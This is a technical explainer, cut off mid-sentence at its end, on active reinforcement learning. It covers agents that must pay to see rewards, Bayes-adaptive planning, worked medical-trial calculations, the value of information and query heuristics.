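# Active reinforcement learning: when an agent must pay to see its reward

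## Choosing an action and whether to pay to see its reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a numerical score, called the reward, and over time it shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total reward. Most of the field assumes that the agent sees the reward after every action. In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees a reward only if it pays a known price, but the rewards it doesn't see still count towards its total. At every step it must therefore choose an action and decide whether to pay to see the reward.

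Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, introduce the problem with a medical trial of two treatments. Both treatments are cheap to give, but each new patient adds £5,000 to the bill because doctors have to evaluate the result. After 200 patients, the average results are almost level, and the doctors must decide whether to continue. At some point one more evaluation cannot be worth another £5,000, but the standard theory of such trials doesn't include that cost. Hospitals face this decision in practice. Bartha, Davidson and colleagues (2013), in *Value of information*, studied a trial of a fluid treatment for elderly patients with hip fractures. The team planned to recruit 460 people. The results for the first 100 were statistically uncertain, and the team used a cost-effectiveness model to assess whether it was still reasonable to fund the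 rest.

The other motive is human feedback. It is hard to write a formula for how well an agent drives through a busy city or holds a conversation, but people can readily judge both, using ideas such as safety and enjoyment. David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a person can instead score the agent's actions as they happen. That spares the designers from scoring situations that never arise, but every score takes somebody's time, and the agent could save some of that time by not asking for scores it can already predict. Krueger and colleagues first presented this formulation at a machine-learning workshop in 2016, and the text went online in 2020. Evans's paper with Sebastian Schulze came out between those dates.

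### Markov decision processes and bandits

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. At time step $t$ the agent sees the current state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The reward is then a random draw from $R(s_t, a_t)$, and the next state is a random draw from $P(s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that both draws depend only on the current state and action. For a robot on a grid, the state is its square, the actions are steps in four directions, the transition function gives the square where each step leads, and the reward might be 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere.

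A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward it collects. Many problems are divided into episodes. In each episode, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, then goes back to the start and keeps what it has learned. The horizon is the number of steps or episodes left in which it can use that knowledge. When a problem has no natural end, theorists usually multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so that the total stays finite.

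A multi-armed bandit is an MDP with a single state. The name comes from slot machines. The agent chooses among several arms, each with its own fixed reward distribution, and does not know which arm has the highest average reward. The medical trial is a bandit with two arms, in which each patient is a time step and a recovery is a reward of 1. One patient's treatment does not affect the next patient's condition, so only knowledge carries over between steps, which makes bandits the cleanest setting for studying the value of knowledge.

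### The price of a look

Schulze and Evans define an active reinforcement learning problem as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \tau, c)$. The first five entries are an ordinary MDP with horizon $\tau$. The last, $c > 0$, is the query cost, the price of seeing one reward, in the same units as the rewards themselves. The agent knows everything in the tuple at the outset except $P$ and $R$. At each step it chooses a pair $(i_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is an ordinary action and $i_t$ is 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it does not. Its return by time $T$ is

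$$\text{Return}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big( R(s_t, a_t) - i_t\, c \big).$$

Suppose that $c = 0.5$ and that three actions earn rewards of 1, 0 and 1. An agent that pays to see only the first reward has a return of $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, even though it never saw the third reward. If it pays every time, its return is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. The return includes every reward, seen or unseen, just as a patient recovers or fails to even if no doctor evaluates the outcome.

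The reward and the next state come from the same distributions whether $i_t$ is 0 or 1, so an agent that already knew $R$ would never pay, and a query is worth its cost only if it improves later decisions. In the formulation by Krueger and colleagues, the agent decides whether to pay after choosing its action but before seeing the next state, so it cannot base that decision on the next state.

How hard the problem is depends on how $c$ compares with the return the agent can hope for. If $c$ is close to zero, the agent can run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and pay every time. If $c$ is very large, the agent should never pay and should act on its prior beliefs. In the trial, that means choosing the treatment that looked better beforehand and staying with it. The problem is more interesting between these extremes, where the agent has to decide which few rewards are worth paying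 to see.

Active reinforcement learning is named by analogy with active learning, in which an algorithm decides whether to have the next data point labelled. Active learning aims for an accurate model, whereas an agent that pays to see its rewards needs accurate estimates of them only where they would change what it does. Bellinger and colleagues study a different problem in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2021), where rewards are free and the agent pays each time it measures the state it has moved to.

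### A blank is not a zero

An agent that does not pay receives the null reward, ⊥, instead of a number. Schulze and Evans's agent then leaves its reward estimates unchanged. This is right because the agent receives ⊥ whenever it declines to pay, whatever the reward was, so ⊥ is no evidence about the reward. Most reinforcement learning code expects a number at every step, so a programmer might mistakenly record a 0 instead.

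Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example of what goes wrong when an agent treats an unseen reward (⊥) as 0. The agent moves among three states, A, B and C, and looking at a reward is free. A round trip between B and C brings rewards of −1 and +1, for a total of 0, which is the best the agent can do. A round trip between A and B brings −10 and +2, for a total of −8. The agent learns to look at the +2 but not at the −10, which it then counts as 0. It therefore keeps travelling between A and B, where it appears to gain 2 per round trip but actually loses 8.

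Using a neural network does not fix the mistake of treating unseen rewards as zeros. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants on a ten-by-ten grid, where watering a dry plant earned 1 and each request to see the reward cost 0.2. The agent that treated unseen rewards as zeros never stopped making requests, because it recorded $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for watering with a request and 0 for watering without one. A second agent discarded every step on which it had not requested the reward. It ended up making a request whenever it watered a plant, since it had learned about watering only from steps with requests. The agent that came close to the optimum trained a model of the reward function on the rewards it had seen, used the model's predictions in place of the missing rewards, and soon stopped making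 requests.

### What the first formulation leaves out

Krueger and colleagues made the problem tractable by keeping the queries simple. The agent knows the price of a query, which is the same for every action at every step. The answer is immediate and correct, and the agent can ask only about the action it is taking now.

A constant price suits a laboratory test with a list price better than it suits a human evaluator, because keeping a person on call costs money even when no question comes. Krueger and colleagues suggest a price that varies with the situation, perhaps one that the human sets on the spot. In the trial, somebody must also decide how many pounds a recovery is worth before $c$ can be set. At £20,000 per recovery, a £5,000 evaluation is equivalent to a quarter of a recovery, so $c = 0.25$. Such conversions are often infeasible, according to *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential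 Budgeted Learning* (2021), which uses a strict budget for queries instead.

Assuming that the agent sees a reward as soon as it asks excludes slow evaluators. If the agent acts many times a second and a person needs a minute to reach a verdict, the agent takes thousands of actions on old information before the verdict arrives, and must then work out which action it concerned. The earlier TAMER framework, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, models the delay and noise in human responses. However, its teachers typically signal how good an action is in the long run, whereas a query in active reinforcement learning returns only the immediate reward.

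Restricting the agent to asking about its current action makes sense when the person can see something that the agent's description of the state lacks, since the person then has to watch the action to judge it. If the description is complete, the agent could just as well ask about past actions or actions it is only considering. In the bandit model that Yevgeny Seldin and colleagues introduced in 2014, and that *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends, the learner pays $c$ for each arm whose reward it wants to see, including arms it did not play. Under the restriction, an agent that wants to learn about a doubtful action must take it, so it pays the price of the observation and also bears whatever the action loses.

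"Correct" means only that the number shown is the reward the agent actually earned. Because rewards may be random, one observation is rarely enough to estimate the average reward. For example, a doctor can see whether one patient recovered but needs many patients to estimate the recovery rate. The assumption excludes faulty sensors and mistaken or unavailable evaluators. These cases led Parisi and colleagues to the monitored MDP, in which a second process determines when the agent sees the reward.

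### Beliefs, and what an observation is worth

To judge whether seeing a reward is worth the cost, the agent needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the unknown rewards and transitions. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of each possibility proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observation if that possibility were true.

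When rewards are either 0 or 1, with an unknown success rate $p$, the agent's belief about $p$ can be a Beta distribution, Beta$(a, b)$, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. A success has probability $p$, so observing one multiplies the density by $p$ and gives Beta$(a+1, b)$. A failure gives Beta$(a, b+1)$ in the same way, and an unobserved reward leaves both numbers unchanged. So $a$ and $b$ work as running tallies, and the expected success rate is $a/(a+b)$. Beta$(1,1)$ treats all success rates as equally likely; its mean is 1/2, and a single observation moves the mean to 2/3 or 1/3. Schulze and Evans start their experiments from Beta$(0.5, 0.5)$, which favours rates near 0 and 1, so one success raises the mean to 3/4. The agent doesn't have to pay to learn about transitions, because it sees each new state for free.

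Krueger and colleagues take the idea of calculating an observation's value from Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). The expected value of sample information is the expected gain from making a decision after seeing a sample instead of before. The expected value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning the unknown quantity exactly before deciding. It is an upper limit on the expected value of any sample, because a sample can't reveal more than the quantity itself.

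Suppose an agent has two new treatments and a Beta$(1,1)$ belief about the cure rate of each, so both have an expected cure rate of 1/2. The agent pays to evaluate one patient on the first treatment. With probability 1/2 the patient recovers, and later patients get the first treatment, whose expected cure rate is now 2/3. Otherwise they get the second, at 1/2. The average is 7/12, so the evaluation is worth 1/12 of a recovery for each later patient. Perfect information about both treatments would raise the expected cure rate from 1/2 to 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two uniform draws, so it is worth 1/6 of a recovery per patient. At a price of $c = 0.25$, the single evaluation is worth buying if more than three patients are still to come. If only one is still to come, even perfect information is worth less than the price, so the agent should never pay.

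The same calculations partly answer the question about the trial with 200 patients. Suppose each treatment went to 100 people, and 60 recovered on one and 59 on the other. The beliefs are now Beta$(61, 41)$ and Beta$(60, 42)$, and perfect information is worth about 0.023 recoveries per later patient, roughly a seventh of its value at the start. If only ten more people will ever need the treatment, no further evaluation is worth its cost of a quarter of a recovery. If 10,000 will, 200 more evaluations, split evenly between the treatments, cost the equivalent of 50 recoveries and have an expected gain of about 140 recoveries. In medicine, such analyses usually supplement the conventional sample-size calculation rather than replace it, according to *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*.

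In the second case, one more evaluation of either treatment would leave the same treatment in the lead whatever the result, so a single evaluation has no value by itself, however many patients are waiting. The 200 evaluations are worth making only as a group. An agent that decides on one query at a time therefore has to consider the beliefs that later queries might produce. It can do this by treating its own belief as part of the state, a formulation called a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

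## A trial of one unproven treatment, solved by planning over beliefs

The medical trial becomes small enough to solve by hand if doctors already know one of the two treatments well. Suppose the established treatment cures 70% of patients and nobody knows anything about the new one, so the agent starts with a Beta(1,1) belief about its cure rate $p$. There are 200 patients. The agent gains 1 for each recovery and loses 0.5 each time it checks whether a patient recovered.

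If every patient gets the established treatment, the expected number of recoveries is 140. An agent that somehow knew $p$ would give everybody the better treatment. It would gain $p - 0.7$ per patient whenever $p$ is above 0.7, and averaged over the belief that comes to

$$\int_{0.7}^{1} (p - 0.7)\, dp = \frac{0.3^2}{2} = 0.045.$$

Perfect information is therefore worth 0.045 recoveries per patient, or 9 over the whole trial. The agent must pay for information one patient at a time, so it can gain only part of those 9.

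### Turning the trial into a planning problem

An agent that knows how an MDP works only needs to plan. The agent in the trial doesn't know $p$, but it can work out in advance how its belief would change after any outcome. Schulze and Evans use this to turn active reinforcement learning into ordinary planning.

The first step is to combine each treatment with the choice of whether to query, which turns the trial's two actions into four. Querying the established treatment is pointless, since its cure rate is already known. Giving the new treatment without a query makes sense only if the agent expects it to be better, because otherwise the patient bears the risk and the agent learns nothing.

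They then add the null reward ⊥ to the possible observations, and the agent leaves its belief unchanged whenever it sees one.

The last step is to make the belief part of the state. Each state of the new problem, often called a hyperstate, pairs the environment's state with the agent's belief. In the trial every patient arrives in the same condition, so only the belief matters, and two numbers $a$ and $b$ describe it. Querying the new treatment changes the belief from Beta$(a,b)$ to Beta$(a+1,b)$ with probability $a/(a+b)$ and to Beta$(a,b+1)$ otherwise. The other three actions don't change the belief. The agent knows all these probabilities before the first patient arrives, so the new problem is a fully known MDP, called the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

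Guez, Silver and Dayan, in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, define the same kind of problem using the agent's whole history instead of the belief, then observe that unordered counts can replace the history. In the trial, one success and one failure lead to Beta(2,2) in either order. Their problem has unknown transitions and known rewards, the reverse of the trial, but the construction is the same.

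Write $m = a/(a+b)$ for the expected cure rate of the new treatment, and $V_n(a,b)$ for the most that the agent can expect to earn from $n$ remaining patients. Then $V_0 = 0$ and

$$V_n(a,b) = \max \begin{cases} 0.7 + V_{n-1}(a,b) \\ m + V_{n-1}(a,b) \\ m - 0.5 + m\,V_{n-1}(a+1,b) + (1-m)\,V_{n-1}(a,b+1). \end{cases}$$

The three lines correspond to the established treatment, the new treatment without a query, and the new treatment with one. A computer can calculate every value by starting from the last patient and working back. A policy that attains these values is called Bayes-optimal. It has the best average result over the cure rates the agent considers possible, weighted by the agent's belief in each, though another policy might do better for any particular cure rate. Guez and colleagues point out that its expected result can never exceed that of an agent that knows the true cure rate.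 In the trial, that limit is 149.

### Two successes in a row

Suppose the agent gives the first patient the new treatment, pays to see the outcome, and must then choose one treatment for everyone else. The new treatment's expected cure rate is 1/3 after a failure and 2/3 after a success, both below the established treatment's 0.7. The remaining patients get the established treatment either way, so the query cannot affect them, whether there are 199 of them or 200 million.

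A second query changes this, because after two successes the belief is Beta(3,1), and the new treatment's expected cure rate of 3/4 is higher than the established treatment's. One plan is to query the first patient, query the second only if the first recovered, and switch to the new treatment for good if both did. After any failure, the agent goes back to the established treatment.

Working backwards, and counting only the gain over giving everybody the established treatment:

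- After two successes, 198 patients remain, and each gains $0.75 - 0.7 = 0.05$. The total is 9.9.
- After one success, the second patient loses $0.7 - 2/3 = 1/30$ in expectation, the query costs 0.5, and with probability 2/3 the agent goes on to collect the 9.9. That makes $6.6 - 0.533 = 6.067$.
- At the start, the first patient loses 0.2, the query costs 0.5, and with probability 1/2 the agent reaches the position worth 6.067. The plan is therefore worth $3.033 - 0.7 = 2.33$.

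Adding up the plan's expected gains and losses gives the same answer. The chance of two successes is $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$, so the expected gain from switching is $198 \times 0.05 / 3 = 198/60 = 3.3$. Giving the first two patients the treatment that looks worse has expected losses of 0.2 and 1/60. The plan uses 1.5 queries on average, at a cost of 0.75. The net gain is 2.33, for an expected total of 142.33.

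Since the agent is free to follow this plan, 2.33 is a lower bound on what the Bayes-optimal policy gains, but not a close one. Waiting for four successes in a row before switching lowers the chance of a switch to 1/5 but raises the expected cure rate after it to 5/6. The 196 remaining patients contribute 5.23 in expectation, and subtracting 1.22 for the queries and lost recoveries leaves a net gain of 4.01. Even this plan gives up too easily. One success and one failure lead to Beta(2,2), and with 198 patients left, continuing and switching after five more successes in a row is still worth about 0.29. For an upper bound, any plan that tests the new treatment loses 0.7 on its first patient and can gain at most 8.96 from the other 199, so no plan gains more than about 8.26.

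These figures are all averages over the agent's belief, and the two-success plan in particular is a gamble. If the true cure rate is 0.8, the plan gains about 12. If the true rate is 0.5, the first two patients still both recover a quarter of the time, and the agent then gives the worse treatment to everyone who follows, so the plan loses about 11 on average. The chance that the new treatment is the worse one is still 34% after two successes, and it falls to 17% after four.

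### The cure rate as a hidden state

The same trial fits a second standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the state directly. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and it keeps a belief about the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains that an agent can treat the unknown parameters of its environment as unobservable states. The idea goes back to Feldbaum's 1961 work in control theory.

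In the trial the hidden state is $p$, which is fixed before the first patient arrives and which no action changes. A query produces a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise. Every other action produces ⊥ whatever $p$ is, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent's belief unchanged. Unseen rewards can still count toward the agent's total, because the survey's definition of a POMDP keeps rewards and observations separate. In a larger problem, the state includes both a changing part that the agent can see, such as a robot's position, and the reward parameters, which are fixed and hidden.

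Parisi and colleagues argue that their monitored MDPs, in which a separate process decides when the agent sees a reward, are not really POMDPs. An agent in a monitored MDP can't judge its actions without rewards, but it always knows its state and can use that knowledge to explore, whereas an agent in a POMDP has to infer its state from its observations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this the key distinction between the two models.

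The distinction is real for an agent that has finished learning. A doctor who knows both cure rates needs no memory to prescribe the better treatment, but a robot that knows every reward and can't tell which room it is in must remember its past observations. The distinction is also reasonable for the learner in that work, which starts without a prior and aims to end up with the best policy. But while an agent is still learning, the visible state is not enough for it to act well. The hundredth patient looks exactly like the first, but the right treatment depends on what the agent saw in between. Once the agent has a prior over the rewards, deciding what to learn is a POMDP by the standard definition, which does not require the hidden part of the state to change.

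Treating the problem as a POMDP lets us apply existing POMDP methods and theorems directly, including one about the shape of the value function. It doesn't make planning faster, according to the survey. On the same reading, ordinary reinforcement learning with free rewards is also a POMDP, so the label isn't specific to problems with hidden rewards.

The trial is easier than many POMDPs because $p$ never changes, so an observation from the first patient is as informative on the last day as on the first. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) uses the same doubling of actions, with one variant that includes an observation and one that doesn't, for problems in which the agent observes the state itself and each observation reduces the reward. The state in those problems keeps changing, so an observation can go out of date.

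### Why the second query is worth more than the first

With a fixed number of steps left, the optimal value in a POMDP is a convex function of the belief, made up of linear pieces that each correspond to a plan. An observation can move the belief up or down, but the average belief afterwards equals the belief before. If every belief it could lead to lies on the same linear piece, the average value also stays the same, so an observation has value only if it could move the belief past a kink, where a different plan becomes best.

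An agent that plans to settle on a treatment right after its next query has only two plans, and its value function has a kink at an expected cure rate of 0.7, where the better plan changes. One observation moves the expected rate from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, both below 0.7, so it cannot change which plan is better. Two observations can move the rate to 3/4, which is above 0.7. The value function for the full problem has more pieces, including one for querying again after a success, and that piece makes the first query worthwhile.

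In the next table, the agent observes a fixed number of patients on the new treatment and then picks a treatment for everybody else. The figures are extra recoveries per 1,000 later patients, before any costs.

| Outcomes observed | Expected gain | Added by the last observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 32.1 | 3.6 |
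| 7 | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Perfect information | 45.0 | |

In the trial, the second observation is worth far more than the first, the sixth is worth more than the fifth, and the eighth is worth nothing because it can at most produce a tie between the treatments. The value of observations is therefore not concave, unlike the value of most goods, where each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

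Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz identified the general phenomenon in 1984. They considered information whose amount can vary continuously from none, and showed that under certain conditions the first small amount has no marginal value, so the value of information must show increasing returns over some range. Intuitively, as in the trial, a signal too weak to change the decision has no value. Their proof assumed finitely many states of the world and finitely many signals, which would exclude the trial, where $p$ can be any number between 0 and 1. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give sufficient conditions for the same result in a more general setting, and discuss how hard it is to guarantee that the value of information is concave everywhere. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz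 nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition that depends only on how the information varies near zero. When it holds, the first small amount has no marginal value, whatever the decision maker's preferences.

How often this happens depends partly on how information is measured. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that one natural measure of the amount of information makes its value concave everywhere, while another almost never does. An agent in active reinforcement learning can't choose the unit, because it pays per query.

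Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, studied how to find the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. When many alternatives look identical beforehand, it is often better to ignore some of them than to measure them all equally. Suppose the trial has ten new treatments, each with a Beta(1,1) belief, and the agent can make ten queries. One query on each is worthless, because even a success raises a treatment's estimated recovery rate only to 2/3, which is too low to change the agent's choice. Two queries on each of five treatments give an 87% chance that at least one treatment succeeds both times, and an expected gain of 43 recoveries per 1,000 later patients. Three queries on each of three treatments, with one query left unused, raise the expected gain to 58. Using all ten queries on a single treatment gives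 an expected gain of only 36.

### When one-step rules can be trusted

An agent that follows a one-step rule requests an observation only if that observation alone is worth its cost. In the trial it never requests one, so it gives all 200 patients the established treatment and forgoes a gain of at least 4. Krueger and colleagues explain that one more data point rarely changes which arm looks best, so the rule underestimates the value of information, sometimes putting it at zero.

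The same thing can happen later, for example after four successes in a row. One failure would lower the expected cure rate to 5/7, still above 0.7, so by the one-step rule the agent should stop querying and use the new treatment from then on. But it does slightly better, by about 0.11, if it queries once more and, should that patient not recover, queries again before deciding.

A common alternative is to compare the price with the value of perfect information. The survey describes a method of this kind by Dearden and colleagues, in which the agent adds to each action's expected value the value of learning that action's true value exactly. This avoids the zero, but the agent may then pay too much, since a single query doesn't deliver perfect information. Suppose the trial had only 17 patients. Perfect information would be worth $16 \times 0.045 = 0.72$ to the 16 later ones, slightly more than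 the first query's cost of 0.7, including lost recoveries, so an agent following this rule would query. But it couldn't expect to recoup the expense. The plan that breaks even soonest is to switch after three successes in a row. With $n$ patients it gains $(n-3)/40$ and costs 1.117 on average, so the gain exceeds the cost only with 48 or more patients. With fewer, the Bayes-optimal agent never queries.

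Each rule is reliable in one direction. If a single query is worth more than its full cost, the agent should query, because it could stop right afterwards and still come out ahead. If perfect information is worth less than the cost of one query, the agent should not query. Neither rule is reliable between these two cases, which is where the agent starts in the trial with its 200 patients.

A one-step rule is safer when each further observation is worth less than the one before. Frazier and Powell show that in several classes of selection problem this holds once the agent has measured every alternative often enough, a property they call "eventually concave". Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, reach a similar conclusion for risk-neutral decision-makers, but they restrict the kind of loss because no plausible general result holds.

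The value of the first observations depends on the loss. Suppose the agent had to estimate $p$ and its loss were the squared error. The expected loss is 1/12 before any observation and $\frac{1}{6(k+2)}$ after $k$ observations, so the first observation lowers it by 1/36, the second by 1/72 and the third by 1/120. The returns diminish from the start, and an agent that stops when the next observation isn't worth its price stops at the right time. The treatment and the belief are the same as before, so the flat stretch at the beginning comes only from the choice between two treatments.

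The flat stretch also disappears if the agent expects more information anyway. If a doctor has promised to reveal the second patient's outcome for free, the first query is worth up to 3.3 recoveries, because its result and the free one could both be successes. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) models this effect and tests it in the laboratory. People who know that they will receive free information later have a reason to buy small amounts that would otherwise be worthless to them.

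### Querying first and then never again

In a bandit where each query subtracts the same amount from the agent's return, the optimal agent queries for a while and then stops for good. Krueger and colleagues explain that if the agent doesn't query now, it faces the next step with the same information and fewer steps in which to use it, so a query can only become less valuable.

An exchange argument shows that the agent loses nothing by making all its queries first. Suppose a plan treats patient 10 without a query and then queries patient 11. If the agent instead queries patient 10 and treats patient 11 without a query, its belief just before the query is the same, because it learned nothing from patient 10 in the original plan. The query cost and the chances of success and failure are therefore also the same. The agent can now use the query's result when it chooses patient 11's treatment,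 so the swapped plan is at least as good as the original. Repeating the swap moves every query to the front.

So once the agent in the trial goes back to the established treatment, it never returns to the new one, because nothing that happens afterwards can change its beliefs.

Each condition in the argument matters. If the price varied, the agent might wait for a cheaper moment. If another hospital joined the trial with 1,000 more patients, a query that wasn't worth its price before could become worth it. If the illness changed and the cure rate drifted, old results would lose relevance and the agent might have to start paying for queries again. The argument also fails in an MDP with several states, because knowing the reward may be worth more in the next state. The agent may then skip a query at one step and make one at the next, in every episode.

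### How many beliefs there are

The exchange argument also reduces the number of states. While the agent is still querying, it has queried every patient so far, so it can work out how many patients are left from the number of outcomes it has seen. A state in the trial is then a number of successes and a number of failures that add up to at most 200. There are 20,301 such pairs, which a computer can work through almost instantly.

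For $K$ unknown treatments, the agent needs two counts for each, and Krueger and colleagues give the size of the belief MDP as of order $n^{2K}$ for $n$ steps. The time to solve it grows at the same rate. With 200 patients, two unknown treatments give about 70 million combinations of counts, and three give about 99 billion. For a bandit with six arms and 10,000 steps, $n^{2K}$ is $10^{48}$. The growth is polynomial in $n$ for fixed $K$, but solving a problem of this size exactly is still impractical.

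Unknown transitions increase the number of hyperstates, because the agent updates its belief about where an action leads after every step. If any state can follow any other, the agent could reach $|S|^t$ hyperstates after $t$ steps, according to the survey. Exact solutions are therefore limited to very small problems. For larger ones, researchers use heuristics that estimate when to stop observing the reward, or a tree search that samples only some of the possible futures.

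## When to stop paying in a bandit with many arms

Exact planning is impractical for a bandit with six unknown arms and 10,000 steps, so the agent needs a rule of thumb for which arm to query next and when to stop. It should still make all its queries first and then commit to one arm, because the exchange argument doesn't depend on the number of arms.

Krueger and colleagues score an agent by its expected regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the best arm, plays it at every step and never pays:

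$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\big)\right].$$

Here $n$ is the horizon, which the agent knows, $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays at that step and 0 otherwise. One of the test problems has six arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and 0 otherwise. If the agent pulls the second arm 100 times and pays $c = 2$ each time, its regret is $100 \times (0.2 + 2) = 220$, of which 200 is the price of the queries.

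### Why the regret grows faster

Suppose two arms differ by a gap $\Delta$ in average reward. The random error in an average of $m$ observations shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so it takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell which arm is better. In an ordinary bandit, the agent gives up $\Delta$ in reward each time it observes the worse arm, so it loses about $1/\Delta$ in total finding the better one. An agent that skips this and picks the wrong arm loses $n\Delta$ over $n$ rounds. The worst gap for the agent is $\Delta = 1/\sqrt n$, where both losses are about $\sqrt n$. A wider gap takes fewer observations to detect, and a narrower gap reduces the loss from picking the wrong arm.

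In an active bandit, each observation costs at least $c$, however close the arms are, so finding the better of two arms whose mean rewards differ by $\Delta$ costs about $c/\Delta^2$. Playing the worse arm for all $n$ rounds loses $n\Delta$. These losses are equal when $\Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}$, and each is then $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. If $n$ grows a thousandfold, worst-case regret grows about 32-fold in an ordinary bandit and 100-fold in an active one.

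The same reasoning gives a rough number of queries. If the agent makes $m$ queries, it pays $cm$, and its remaining error costs about $1/\sqrt m$ at each step. The total,

$$cm + \frac{n}{\sqrt m}, \qquad \text{is smallest at} \qquad m = \left(\frac{n}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ that is about 184 queries at $c = 2$ and 22 at $c = 50$. These are order-of-magnitude figures, since the calculation ignores constants, logarithms and the number of arms. Splitting the queries evenly among $K$ arms multiplies the best $m$ by $K^{1/3}$, which gives about 335 and 39 for six arms. The total is not very sensitive to $m$. At $c = 2$, making half or twice the best number of queries raises it by 11% to 14%.

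The $n^{2/3}$ rate puts active bandits among the "hard" games of partial monitoring, a general theory of learning from incomplete feedback. Worst-case regret is zero for "trivial" games and grows as $n^{1/2}$ for "easy" ones, $n^{2/3}$ for "hard" ones and $n$ for "hopeless" ones. Partial monitoring algorithms can achieve the best growth rate without considering the size of the query cost $c$, because a constant cost doesn't affect the rate. It does affect the regret at any particular horizon, which Krueger and colleagues wanted to reduce.

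### No separate score for each arm

Many bandit algorithms are index rules, which score each arm using only what the agent knows about that arm and then play the arm with the highest score. John Gittins proved in 1979 that a rule of this kind is optimal for ordinary bandits with independent arms and geometrically discounted rewards.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which no index rule can be optimal. An agent must pick one of three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value $\lambda$. Before it picks, the agent can pay to learn the exact value of the first option, the second, or both, at 0.2 each.

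Suppose $\lambda = 0$. Without paying, the agent would pick the second option, which has an average value of 1. If it checks the first option, it finds a value of 1.5 half the time and otherwise falls back on the second, for an average of 1.25, or 1.05 after the fee. Checking the second option first is worth only 1.0125, because if that option turns out to be bad, the agent has no good fallback and must pay again to check the first.

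Now suppose $\lambda = 1$. Starting with the second option is worth 1.2 and starting with the first only 1.1375, because the third option is now an acceptable fallback. The order of the first two options has reversed, although the agent's knowledge of them is the same. An index rule would give each option the same score in both cases, so it would choose wrongly in at least one case.

The example has a single final choice, but it also applies to an active bandit with a long horizon. If the agent will play its chosen arm about $n$ times and a query costs $0.2n$, the rewards it earns during one or two queries hardly matter.

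Hay and colleagues also bound the number of queries an optimal agent makes. On average, it makes no more than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a query, since otherwise it would spend more than it could gain. In the trial of one unproven treatment, perfect information was worth 9 recoveries and a query cost 0.5, so the average is at most 18 queries. A single run can take more, but for a choice between one known and one unknown option, starting from a Beta(1,1) belief, they prove a limit that holds in every run. For the trial, that limit is 81 queries.

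### The multi-step knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient of an arm is the expected rise in the highest estimated average reward after one more observation of that arm. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, credit the name to Peter Frazier. Because a single observation often changes no decision, the multi-step version considers $m$ observations of the same arm together. When beliefs are normal distributions, the value has a formula:

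$$\nu(m) = \tilde\sigma_m\, f\!\left(-\frac{d}{\tilde\sigma_m}\right), \qquad f(z) = z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the arm's estimate and the best estimate among the other arms, and $\tilde\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the change that $m$ observations would make to the arm's estimate. The standard normal distribution has density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. The agent can compute the gain over the remaining steps, $(n-m)\,\nu(m)$, for several values of $m$ and keep querying if the gain exceeds the price $cm$ for any of them.

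Krueger and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute the multi-step value for rewards of 0 and 1, so they approximated the beliefs and the rewards with normal distributions. If a normal distribution with the same mean and variance replaces the Beta(1,1) belief in the trial, the formula gives gains of 9.4, 17.7 and 22.7 recoveries per 1,000 later patients for one, two and three observations. The exact gains are 0, 16.7 and 25.0. The approximation is close for two and three observations, but it overestimates the gain from one because a normally distributed estimate always has some chance of passing 0.7.

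### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a cheaper rule, the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH). The agent estimates the number of consecutive queries, $\hat m$, that it would take to change its mind about which arm is best. It pays for the next reward only if

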